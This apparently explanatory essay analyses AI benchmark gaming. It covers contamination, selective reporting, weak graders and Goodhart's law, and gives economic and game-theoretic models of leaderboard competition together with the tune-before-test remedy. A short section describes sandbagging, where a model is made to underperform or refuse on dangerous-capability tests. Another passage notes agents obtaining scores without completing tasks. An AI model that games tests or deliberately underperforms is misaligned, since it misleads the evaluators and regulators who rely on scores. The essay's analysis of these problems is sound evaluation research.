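# The benchmark arms race: why AI developers claim capability and how test designers respond

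## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed procedure for testing models, made up of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring. The term comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). AI benchmarks similarly let people compare models from different companies on equal, or apparently equal, terms.

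Benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Some changed the course of the field, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the best AI systems could not beat plain statistical methods, which helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and interest returned.

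High scores now bring AI developers customers, investment and attention, so developers have reason to raise their scores by any means the rules allow, and sometimes by breaking them. Benchmark gaming means raising a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Test designers respond with secret questions, limits on attempts and harder successor tests, and developers then adapt to these measures.

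Besides developers and test designers, a third group of people makes decisions based on benchmark scores, usually with little other information. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) include in this group engineers, buyers choosing a model, operators and regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on the state of AI. Some of these decisions have legal consequences. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

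### From items to a rank

MMLU, one of the best-known language-model benchmarks, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, or items. Software called the harness turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the model and collects the reply. The harness also sets how many attempts the model gets, how long it may take and whether it may use tools such as web search. A grader then decides whether the reply is correct. For a multiple-choice item, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare a letter with an answer key. For a programming task it may be a set of automatic tests, and for an essay it may be another AI model or a person. The model's score is the percentage of items it gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by that score.

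Each of these steps affects the result, and the harness affects it more than one might expect. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) ran MMLU on 56 models in two formats. The usual format lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. The "cloze" format shows the model only the question and checks which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. In the usual format, models from after November 2023 clearly outscored older models trained with the same amount of computing power. In the cloze format, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The questions were the same, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more.

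A score therefore reflects the model, the test items, the harness and the grader together, but readers seldom learn the details of all four. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that one benchmark may have several leaderboards, often with different set-ups and scoring criteria.

A benchmark score is supposed to reflect a model's underlying ability at the work itself, but it is less certain evidence of this than a percentage suggests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many rest on unclear definitions. Branford and Kraft, citing the same review, report that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what was being measured or gave none.

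### A worked example

Suppose that a model would get 70% right on an endless supply of questions of a certain kind. A test designer draws 500 of them. The model will not score exactly 70%, because the draw may happen to be a little easy or a little hard for it. The standard error, which is the typical size of this deviation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a score between 66% and 74%. A comparison between two models is noisier still, since both scores wobble: two models near 70% need to differ by almost 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, although comparing their answers item by item can narrow that. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

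Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat scores as estimates with an error attached, but most do not. The Oxford review found statistical tests in only 16% of its benchmarks. The formula above can also understate the error, because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same item differently on each run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models' scores, cites Miller's finding that errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the ones usually reported. It also re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a "winner's curse", in which the top score tends to be too high because the model that comes first among many noisy scores was probably lucky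 as well as good.

Now suppose that 100 of the 500 items leaked into the model's training data, and that the model answers all of those correctly from memory. It still gets 70% of the other 400 right, which is 280 items. Its total is 380 out of 500, or 76%, which is 6 points higher than before even though its ability hasn't changed.

If a fraction *f* of the items has leaked and the true success rate is *p*, the expected score is *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). This assumes perfect recall of the leaked items, which real models may not have. Leaks inflate the scores of weaker models more. If 100 of 500 items leaked, a model with a true rate of 50% would gain 10 points, while one at 90% would gain only 2. A larger test with the same fraction leaked has the same inflation. A model with a true rate of 70% has an expected score of 76% with either 500 or 50,000 items, though the larger test reduces the standard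 error to 0.2 points. Even with 500 items, the usual error bar around 76% runs from about 72% to 80% and excludes the true rate, because error bars account for chance in the draw of questions but not for leaks.

### Five ways for a score to rise

The welcome way is that the model gets better at the work. Leaderboards exist to detect this, and it breaks no rule.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in the training data, as in the example. Deliberate contamination is about the oldest recognised offence in machine learning, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it the most notorious. But developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web, so a developer can contaminate a model without knowing it. Accidental contamination inflates the score as much as deliberate contamination does.

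Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's format and subject without using its items. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because MMLU is multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that this "is not a malpractice", and benchmark rules often do not exclude it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an edge, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. The comparison is fair as far as the rules go, but someone buying a model wants to know how well it works and may have no use for its skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

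Selective reporting can make a model look more capable without changing it. A developer tests several versions of a model, or one version on several benchmarks, and publishes only the best results. Every published number can be accurate. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the leaderboard. Cohere, an AI developer, recommended that leaderboards ban withdrawing results after submission, which suggests that at least some had allowed it.

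The last way a score can mislead is through a weak grader, one that accepts answers it should reject. Koyejo writes in *Compass and certificate*, an essay from Stanford, that AI agents can obtain some public scores without completing the task. According to Hardt's essay, graders that are themselves AI models favour their own kind of output. Graders can also reject correct answers. OpenAI reported that some tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject working solutions. Knowledge of such quirks then raises a score, as programming skill does. It is often unclear whether exploiting a grader breaks a rule, because on paper the grader's verdict is the rule. Most people would still call it cheating if a developer did it deliberately.

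On a leaderboard, a rise from 70% to 76% looks the same whichever of these produced it.

As scores rise, a benchmark can also become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues use this term when the top models score close to the highest observed level and no statistical test can reliably tell them apart. On a 500-item test, scores of 94% and 96% are too close to separate with confidence. By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, provided the test was sound and nobody gamed it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers regard as essentially solved because current methods reach about 99.87%. If a test was flawed or gamed, saturation may only show that models have learned to score well on it.

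### Goodhart's law

The general worry about benchmarks predates language models and comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this original and notes that people have since read it much more broadly. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities (quoted in Unintended Consequences, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*).

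For benchmarks, the regularity is that more capable models score higher. It holds as long as nobody prepares for the test, because general ability is then more or less the only way to get a high score. Once a high score is worth money, developers look for easier ways to get one, and training on a hundred leaked test items costs much less than building a better model. Strathern's wording makes it sound as if the measure always fails completely. Goodhart more carefully wrote "tend to", and neither specified how quickly or how much the регularity weakens. According to Hardt, ImageNet kept supporting real improvements for nearly a decade under massive competitive pressure.

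### When benchmarks stopped supplying the training data

ImageNet may have lasted partly because of how benchmarks of its time worked. A designer collected data and split it into a training set and a test set. Every competitor trained on the first and reported results on the second. Since they all used the same training data, a higher score pointed to a better method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that even in the 2010s, researchers who compared language models first adapted all of them to a benchmark with the same training data.

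That custom faded after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Models had become general enough to attempt a new task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, so evaluators no longer needed to train them for each test. Meanwhile, developers had begun to treat choosing training data as part of their craft. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes today's language-model benchmarks as typically providing only test items and leaving the training data to the developer.

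Once models no longer shared a training set, accidental contamination became possible, because no one outside the company, and perhaps no one inside it, knows everything in the training data. Preparation also became unequal. Hardt asks whether one would prefer the weaker student who crammed for the exam or the better student who did not. Test designers did not face that question when every model trained on the same data. Now two models can differ by several points because one developer put more exam practice into the training data, and the leaderboard does not show that difference in preparation.

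### Flawed, and perhaps repairable

Some critics conclude that benchmarking as a whole is unsound. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that the chase for top scores has left benchmarks open to overfitting, gaming and selective reporting. Branford and Kraft go further and doubt that technical fixes can be enough, because the companies with the most to gain from a score also have the most power over how people use it.

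Hardt accepts most of the criticism but draws a different conclusion. He has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine summed up his view of them in October 2026 as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His main evidence is that models have kept their rankings on new data even when their scores changed. In the clearest case, which Koyejo describes, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Other researchers later trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different and noisier dataset, and by Hardt's account the ranking was the same.

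All of that evidence comes from when models shared training sets, and Hardt says the stability does not carry over to today's benchmarks that combine many tasks. On these, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. To restore equal preparation, he favours having the evaluator give every model the same extra training on the same practice material before the test. He, Chen and Zhang have also argued from a game-theoretic model of leaderboards that under such a procedure "benchmarks need not set bad incentives".

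If the 100 leaked items in the worked example had reached every developer, each model's expected score would be 20 points plus four-fifths of its true rate. Every score would be too high and the gaps between models would shrink by a fifth, but the order would be right. If the items had reached only one developer, its model, with a true rate of 70%, would be expected to score 76% and finish ahead of a rival at 74% whose developer had not seen them. Hardt's remedy addresses the unequal preparation that distorts the ranking, but it does not bring the inflated 76% back down to 70%.

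How much an inaccurate score matters depends on who is using it. Koyejo distinguishes between a benchmark used as a compass and one used as a certificate. A team that wants to know which of two models is better needs only a compass, which can rank the models correctly even if their scores are inaccurate. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, because the score itself has to be meaningful, and the regulator cannot try the system out first as a company can. Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to build most of the certificates needed for such decisions about open-ended AI systems in real use.

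## What a high score is worth to a developer

The strongest evidence that high scores benefit developers concerns customers. The evidence about investors is suggestive, and that about press coverage, national prestige and recruitment consists mostly of examples and assertion.

### Customers

Many buyers first see a benchmark score in a sales pitch. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes how results on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs from open-source projects, came to appear regularly in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, the executives who run a company's computing, as evidence that companies act on such scores.

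*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is very probably a survey that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in June 2025. It reported that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks as a first filter, and its example is LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Companies then ran their own tests, tried the models and asked employees what they thought. One executive said, "you still need to assess yourself". Buyers also told the firm that most models now did most tasks well enough, which made price more important.

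So a high score helps a developer onto a buyer's shortlist, but other factors decide which developer the buyer chooses. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports Andreessen Horowitz's next survey, found that 65% of the large companies surveyed preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, because of trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. Capability still attracted customers: 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models at the time. The firm invests in OpenAI, and its respondents were not a random sample.

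Sales data give a firmer number. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing a single line of code. They combined its weekly usage figures with results from Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that runs the same tests on every widely available model. With price, speed and several other features held constant, a model one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the share of usage. Their estimates for separate uses imply a factor of about 20 for programming and less than 2 for trivia.

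That 15 could reflect a model's real quality rather than its score, because the study measures capability by benchmark results. Buyers who follow leaderboards and buyers who try every model would produce much the same pattern. There is some reason to think that quality explains much of it. OpenRouter's customers can test a model cheaply before they commit to it. Caoui (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, also found that users who compared pairs of answers directly tended to prefer models with better benchmark results. If buyers mostly respond to quality, a point that a developer gains by gaming a benchmark is worth much less than a point that comes with real improvement.

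The timing of a high score may also matter. A leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the first-year loss to newer models from rivals. Dollar revenue holds up better, because the whole market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. Still, a developer has good reason to want a high score on launch day, when few customers have had time to judge the model for themselves.

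### Investors, journalists and national prestige

The share price of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, rose and fell with its model's standing in 2026, though it is hard to isolate the effect of the scores. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. Its shares rose 12.62% that day and 26.14% the next, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). Within days the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion. Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) reported this alongside the model's second place on Code Arena, a leaderboard for web development.

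But investors had other reasons to buy. Zhipu had made the model free to download and was offering a subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (2026). Caixin also reported that Zhipu had taken a step towards a second share listing, on Shanghai's technology market.

A month later a rival, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which replaced GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's main index. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices between 15 and 17 July. Zhipu lost 35.1% and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, lost 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which build models but also have other large businesses, lost 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, does not claim that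 the release caused these losses, because over the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell and fighting resumed between the US and Iran. But general bad news does not easily explain why Zhipu fell so much further than Tencent. Investors probably did react to Kimi K3, but they were reacting to the arrival of a strong competitor, and its scores were only part of that news.

Investors look at more than scores. A week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one trading day. R1 roughly matched the best models on several benchmarks, but Taboga attributes the fall mainly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which cast doubt on future demand for chips.

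A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), found that shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by about 1.1 percentage points around the time of 29 releases from leading developers, and by 0.3 points around the time of 36 releases from other developers. The study measures the effect of notable releases on the wider market, not how much a developer earns from a benchmark result. In a 2025 blog post, *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter wrote that leaderboard positions are "worth real money (especially from investors)", but he gave no figures.

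Press coverage of high scores builds developers' reputations and sometimes national pride. The South China Morning Post called GLM-5.2 a new "DeepSeek moment", and *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) presented it as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. It is harder to say what a developer gains from such coverage.

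The effect of high scores on recruitment is conjecture. Researchers may want to join whoever leads the rankings, but leading developers also tend to offer more money and computing power. Many researchers may not follow the rankings at all. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox* (2026). Five had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. The sample is small, but it suggests that some researchers hear about scores second-hand, if at all.

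### Effort on ability and effort on the test

Economists studied rewards of this kind long before AI developers competed for benchmark scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when a worker has several tasks and some are hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than paying for measured results, even if the available measures are good.

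A simple version of their model applies to benchmarks. A developer chooses how much effort to put into underlying ability, *a*₁, and how much into test-specific work, *a*₂. The outcome depends on three formulas:

score = *a*₁ + *g*·*a*₂

reward = *b* × score

cost = ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) + *s*·*a*₁·*a*₂

A unit of real work adds one point to the score, and a unit of test-specific work adds *g* points, so *g* is high for a test that is easy to game. Each point is worth *b* to the developer. The squared terms make each further unit of effort cost more than the last, and *s* measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power. If *s* is zero, doing more of one doesn't change the cost of the other.

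The developer adds effort of each kind until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions, *a*₁ + *s*·*a*₂ = *b* and *a*₂ + *s*·*a*₁ = *g*·*b*, with the solution

*a*₁ = *b*(1 − *s*·*g*)/(1 − *s*²) and *a*₂ = *b*(*g* − *s*)/(1 − *s*²),

provided that neither comes out negative. With *s* = 0.5, the results are:

| How gameable the test is (*g*) | Effort on ability (*a*₁) | Effort on the test (*a*₂) | Score |
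|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2*b* | 4*b* |
| 1.5 | *b*/3 | 4*b*/3 | 7*b*/3 |
| 1 | 2*b*/3 | 2*b*/3 | 4*b*/3 |
| 0.5 | *b* | 0 | *b* |

Suppose a test designer cuts *g* from 1.5 to 0.5. Real effort triples, from *b*/3 to *b*, while the score falls by more than half, from 7*b*/3 to *b*. Better models can therefore score lower on a more resistant test, so low scores on a new test are weak evidence that progress has slowed.

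The developer would rather keep the old, gameable test. Its profit in this model, always half its reward, is 7*b*²/6 on that test and *b*²/2 on the resistant one. This fits Reiter's complaint that announcements of new models often leave out the better-designed leaderboards.

A larger reward does not change how the developer divides its effort. At *g* = 1.5, doubling *b* doubles both kinds of effort, and four-fifths of the total still goes into the test. At *g* = 2 or above, a larger reward leads to no extra effort on ability.

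If *s* is zero, the developer puts *b* into real ability however gameable the test is, and gaming inflates the score without making the model less capable. The value of *s* could even be negative, if practice for a coding test also makes it easier to build a good programming model. A more gameable test would then lead to more real effort, the opposite of what the table shows. But *s* seems more likely to be positive for gaming such as memorising answers, because developers have limited computing power and few top researchers, and that work has no obvious use outside the test.

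In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described a similar case with one performance measure and two activities, and called the useless activity "manipulation". He advised employers to weaken the reward. Nobody can do that for AI developers, because thousands of customers, investors and journalists together set *b*. Test designers can only try to lower *g*. The model also assumes that each point is worth the same, but real rewards often depend on rank.

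There is some evidence that developers direct effort towards their weak spots on leaderboards. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improved more in the LM Arena categories where they were behind their competitors. This is consistent with chasing scores, but developers would presumably want to fix their models' weaknesses even without leaderboards.

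### What holds developers back

Customers who try a model can notice that it works less well than its scores suggest. On a marketplace like OpenRouter, they can switch immediately. Buyers told Wang and colleagues that switching is harder for companies that have built complicated systems around one model, so it matters whether those companies discover the gap before they commit.

Rivals and other outsiders can also re-run a test, and this need not be expensive. Taboga puts the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests at about $2,400 for Kimi K3 and $5,600 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Reiter reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the set-up. Reiter thought the change could perhaps be justified, but it made comparisons with other models meaningless. Outsiders can't re-run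 a developer's private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about the test's contents.

If outsiders find a problem, the damage can spread well beyond one score. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank whose managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales targets. The sham accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the harm to its reputation far worse. Meta faced a smaller embarrassment in 2025 over the version of Llama 4 it entered on LM Arena.

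To include this risk in the multitask model, suppose a developer expects to lose *k* for every unit of test-specific work, because someone may notice. It then behaves as if the test had a gameability of *g* − *k*/*b*, where *b* is the value of a point. With *g* at 1.5 and *k* equal to *b*, the effective gameability is 0.5 and the developer does no test-specific work. If the value of a point doubles while the penalty stays the same, the effective gameability rises to 1 and half the developer's effort goes into test-specific work. A threat to reputation that once deterred gaming may therefore stop working as scores become more valuable.

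Developers can also lower the risk by disclosing a problem with a score when they publish it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, when their launch materials noted signs that models had memorised items from coding benchmarks. The companies deserve credit for these notes, but a buyer who sees only the score in a sales deck will not read them.

### When a developer prefers a low score

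A high score is unwelcome on some tests. A model that does well at hacking or at planning a biological attack may alarm the public, bring legal duties or trigger restrictions under the developer's own safety policy. For such tests *b* can be negative, and the developer has reason to sandbag, which means making the model look less capable than it is. It could use a weak harness, allow few attempts or train the model to refuse the kind of question used in the test, even if the test items are secret.

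A developer can also lower a score honestly, by removing the ability the test measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. If it really lost that much skill, the lower score is accurate. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot publicised the drop, presumably because some customers and officials would welcome it.

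Developers may also have an incentive to play down how much AI is speeding up their own research, since faster progress leaves less time for safety work and can trigger stricter rules. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The August report gave Anthropic's judgement of its own progress, not a benchmark score. The understatement is consistent with the incentive, but METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

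Anthropic also had a reason to claim faster progress. On 10 November it announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and investors may well see faster progress as good news.

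## Why competition for rank does not settle

The multitask model in the previous section gave every extra point the same value. On a leaderboard, a tenth of a point that lifts a model past a rival can be worth far more than five points that overtake nobody. Competition for rank also makes each developer's best choice depend on what the others do. Chen and colleagues analysed this as a game and found that when overtaking takes little enough effort, at least one developer would always do better by changing its choice, whatever fixed choices they all make.

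### The game

The test designer moves first by publishing a benchmark and the rules for running it. After seeing the rules, developers simultaneously decide how much test-specific training to give their models. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

Each developer has a model with underlying ability θ. The developers know the abilities of one another's models, but the designer does not. A developer chooses an amount of test-specific effort, *e*, which can be zero. The model's score is then *v*(θ, *e*). The top-scoring model earns its developer a reward *R*₁, the next one *R*₂, and so on down the leaderboard, and no rank pays more than the rank above it. Effort costs *c*(*e*), which starts at zero, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. The developer wants to maximise

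payoff = *R*(rank) − *c*(*e*).

In this game, a developer's effort raises its model's score without changing the model's ability, θ, so all of that effort is gaming. The test designer wants the ranking to match the order of abilities, but controls only the rules of the test, not the rewards.

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the score. First, if two models receive the same effort, the more able one scores higher. Second, more effort never lowers a score, but it has diminishing returns, and the score eventually levels off. Third, the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. For example, if the weaker model needs 100 more training steps than the stronger one to reach 80%, it needs at least 100 more than the stronger one to reach 90%.

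### Why a stable ranking would be a correct one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each developer picks one amount of effort rather than randomising.

Suppose that in such an equilibrium a weaker model, B, ranked above a stronger one, A. B's developer could save money by letting its score drop to A's level, but it does not, so the higher place must be worth at least that saving. By the third assumption, A's developer could climb to B's level with no more extra effort than B's would save by dropping. A also starts from a lower level of effort, where each extra unit costs no more, so the climb would cost no more than B's saving. The higher place is therefore worth at least the cost of the climb to A's developer, which would climb if the gain exceeded the cost. If the two were exactly equal, B's developer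 could still trim its effort slightly and stay ahead. Either way, one developer would want to change its effort, so this was not an equilibrium.

Any pure equilibrium therefore ranks the models correctly, and it also involves no gaming. The least able model comes last, so its developer gets nothing for its effort and makes none. The second least able model can beat it without any effort, so its developer makes none either, and the same reasoning runs all the way up to the top. (This assumes that the leaderboard does not break ties in favour of the weaker model.)

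### When no stable ranking exists

The only possible pure equilibrium is the one in which nobody does any test-specific work. It fails if any developer would gain by overtaking the model directly above. If *e*ᵣ is the least effort that takes the model in place *r* past the model in place *r* − 1, that happens when

*c*(*e*ᵣ) < *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ.

If overtaking the developer one place above takes less effort than the extra reward is worth anywhere on the leaderboard, the game has no pure equilibrium. Only neighbouring places need to be checked because, by the third assumption, jumping several places takes at least as much effort as all the single overtakes combined and earns only the sum of their rewards.

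Developers keep trying to overtake one another when the gaps in reward between neighbouring ranks are large. Chen and colleagues say this in their paper, but in one passage they write that it happens when rewards are "sufficiently flat", which is the opposite of what their theorem implies. If first and second place brought the same reward, nobody would spend anything to swap them. The pressure to overtake is at the top when only the winner gains anything, and around tenth and eleventh place when the first ten places are rewarded equally. Rewards that decline gently from rank to rank give developers less reason to overtake anywhere.

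The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks create games with no equilibrium. The theorem is narrower. It applies only when overtaking a rival takes little enough effort, and that effort varies between benchmarks. The condition is easiest to meet when models' scores are close together, as they are on saturated tests and on very hard new ones, where every model does badly.

### Two developers and a $5 million prize

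Suppose model A would score 72% and model B 70% without test-specific training. Each developer can buy up to ten extra points at $1 million per point. First place is worth $5 million more than second, and A wins ties.

If neither developer prepares for the test, A comes first. But B's developer can then pay slightly more than $2 million to pass 72% and gain $5 million. A's developer can respond by paying for a slightly higher score than B's. B's developer will never spend more than $5 million, so B will not go above 75%. If A's developer pays $3 million to reach 75%, B's developer does best to spend nothing. But then the $3 million is wasted, because A would have come first with 72%. A's developer would therefore rather spend nothing too, and the cycle starts again.

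No other pair of fixed amounts is stable either. If B is ahead, its developer could spend less and still lead. If A is ahead, B's developer has wasted any money it spent. If first place had been worth only $1.5 million more than second, B's developer would have spent nothing, and the correct ranking would have been stable.

The theorem covers only pure strategies, and this example has an equilibrium in which both developers randomise. The example is a kind of all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, and A has a head start. Vu and Loiseau (2021) worked out the equilibria of such auctions in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*. When the head start is smaller than the prize, the auction has exactly one equilibrium, which is mixed.

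In that equilibrium, each developer does no test-specific work 40% of the time. The rest of the time, A's developer spends a random amount between zero and $3 million, and B's spends between $2 million and $5 million, with every amount in the range equally likely. B finishes first with probability

0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.42.

So the weaker model tops the leaderboard 42% of the time. Together, the two developers spend an average of $3 million on test preparation to compete for a $5 million prize. On average, B's developer breaks even and A's keeps $2 million. If neither had prepared, A's developer would have kept the full $5 million.

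This weakens the theory's reassuring result that the ranking comes out right, because a mixed equilibrium, unlike a pure one, can give the wrong order. Developers do not know exactly how hard their rivals have prepared, and to an outside observer that uncertainty may look much like randomization, even though developers presumably do not set their training budgets at random.

The game also assumes that developers know one another's abilities exactly, that scores contain no random error, and that everyone moves once, although real developers release new models every few months. Chen and colleagues propose adding noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors next. Noise could reduce the competition somewhat, since a developer would have less reason to pursue a gain of a tenth of a point if luck could erase it.

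### Giving every model the same practice

A designer who cannot change the rewards can still make overtaking harder. In the published version of their work on training on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed giving every finished model further training, known as fine-tuning, on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. Chen and colleagues call this procedure tune-before-test and treat it as a rule the designer announces in advance. If the shared training amounts to Δ, a model's score becomes *v*(θ, Δ + *e*), and the developer chooses its own effort *e* knowing that Δ is coming.

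Shared training makes earlier preparation matter less, because it helps a model that has never seen the format a lot and a well-practised model only a little. It also never makes overtaking easier. As Δ rises, so does the score the weaker model has to beat, and by the third assumption its handicap at that higher score is at least as large as before. Once Δ is large enough that no developer would benefit from overtaking its neighbour, there is an equilibrium in which no developer does test-specific work and the ranking is correct.

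"Never becomes cheaper" is a weak guarantee, and how much the remedy helps depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the example above, every point costs the same up to the limit of ten. If shared training adds five points, A scores 77% and B scores 75%, and B's developer can still overtake A for just over $2 million. The remedy doesn't change the incentive until shared training adds eight points, which brings A to 80%, the highest score B can reach.

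In practice, returns seem to diminish much faster than that. Chen and colleagues trained five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for ability. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps (144 examples) would be enough to change one of the ranks. After 3,000 steps of shared training, it would take 384,668 extra steps (about 3 million examples).

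Nobody ran 384,668 steps. The actual training runs stopped at 3,000, and the larger number comes from extending the fitted curves to about 130 times that length. The fitted formula is

logit(normalised score) = α + β·log(1 + *e*),

where the logit stretches out differences near the top of the scale, and α and β vary from model to model. Solving for *e* gives an exponential, so small errors in the fit make a large difference. If the weaker model's β were 10% higher and everything else stayed the same, the answer would fall to under 120,000 steps. That would still put off most developers, but the six-digit precision means little.

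A little shared training may be enough to stabilise a ranking. Suppose a developer would be willing to run up to 1,000 training steps to move up one place. For the pair of Qwen models whose order was hardest to stabilise, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of shared training would remove the incentive to overtake. The number is this low partly because the weaker model improved only about a third as fast as the stronger one. By the same formula, two models that improved equally fast would need about 73 steps.

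The three assumptions also largely held on eight other benchmarks, with a few anomalies. On one of these benchmarks, HellaSwag, no amount of extra training let a smaller model catch a larger one, so nobody would have had a reason to game it. But the models tested came from one family and differed greatly in size, while models from rival companies are often much closer in ability. The Winogrande results may therefore overstate how well the remedy works.

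### Does the remedy work outside the theory?

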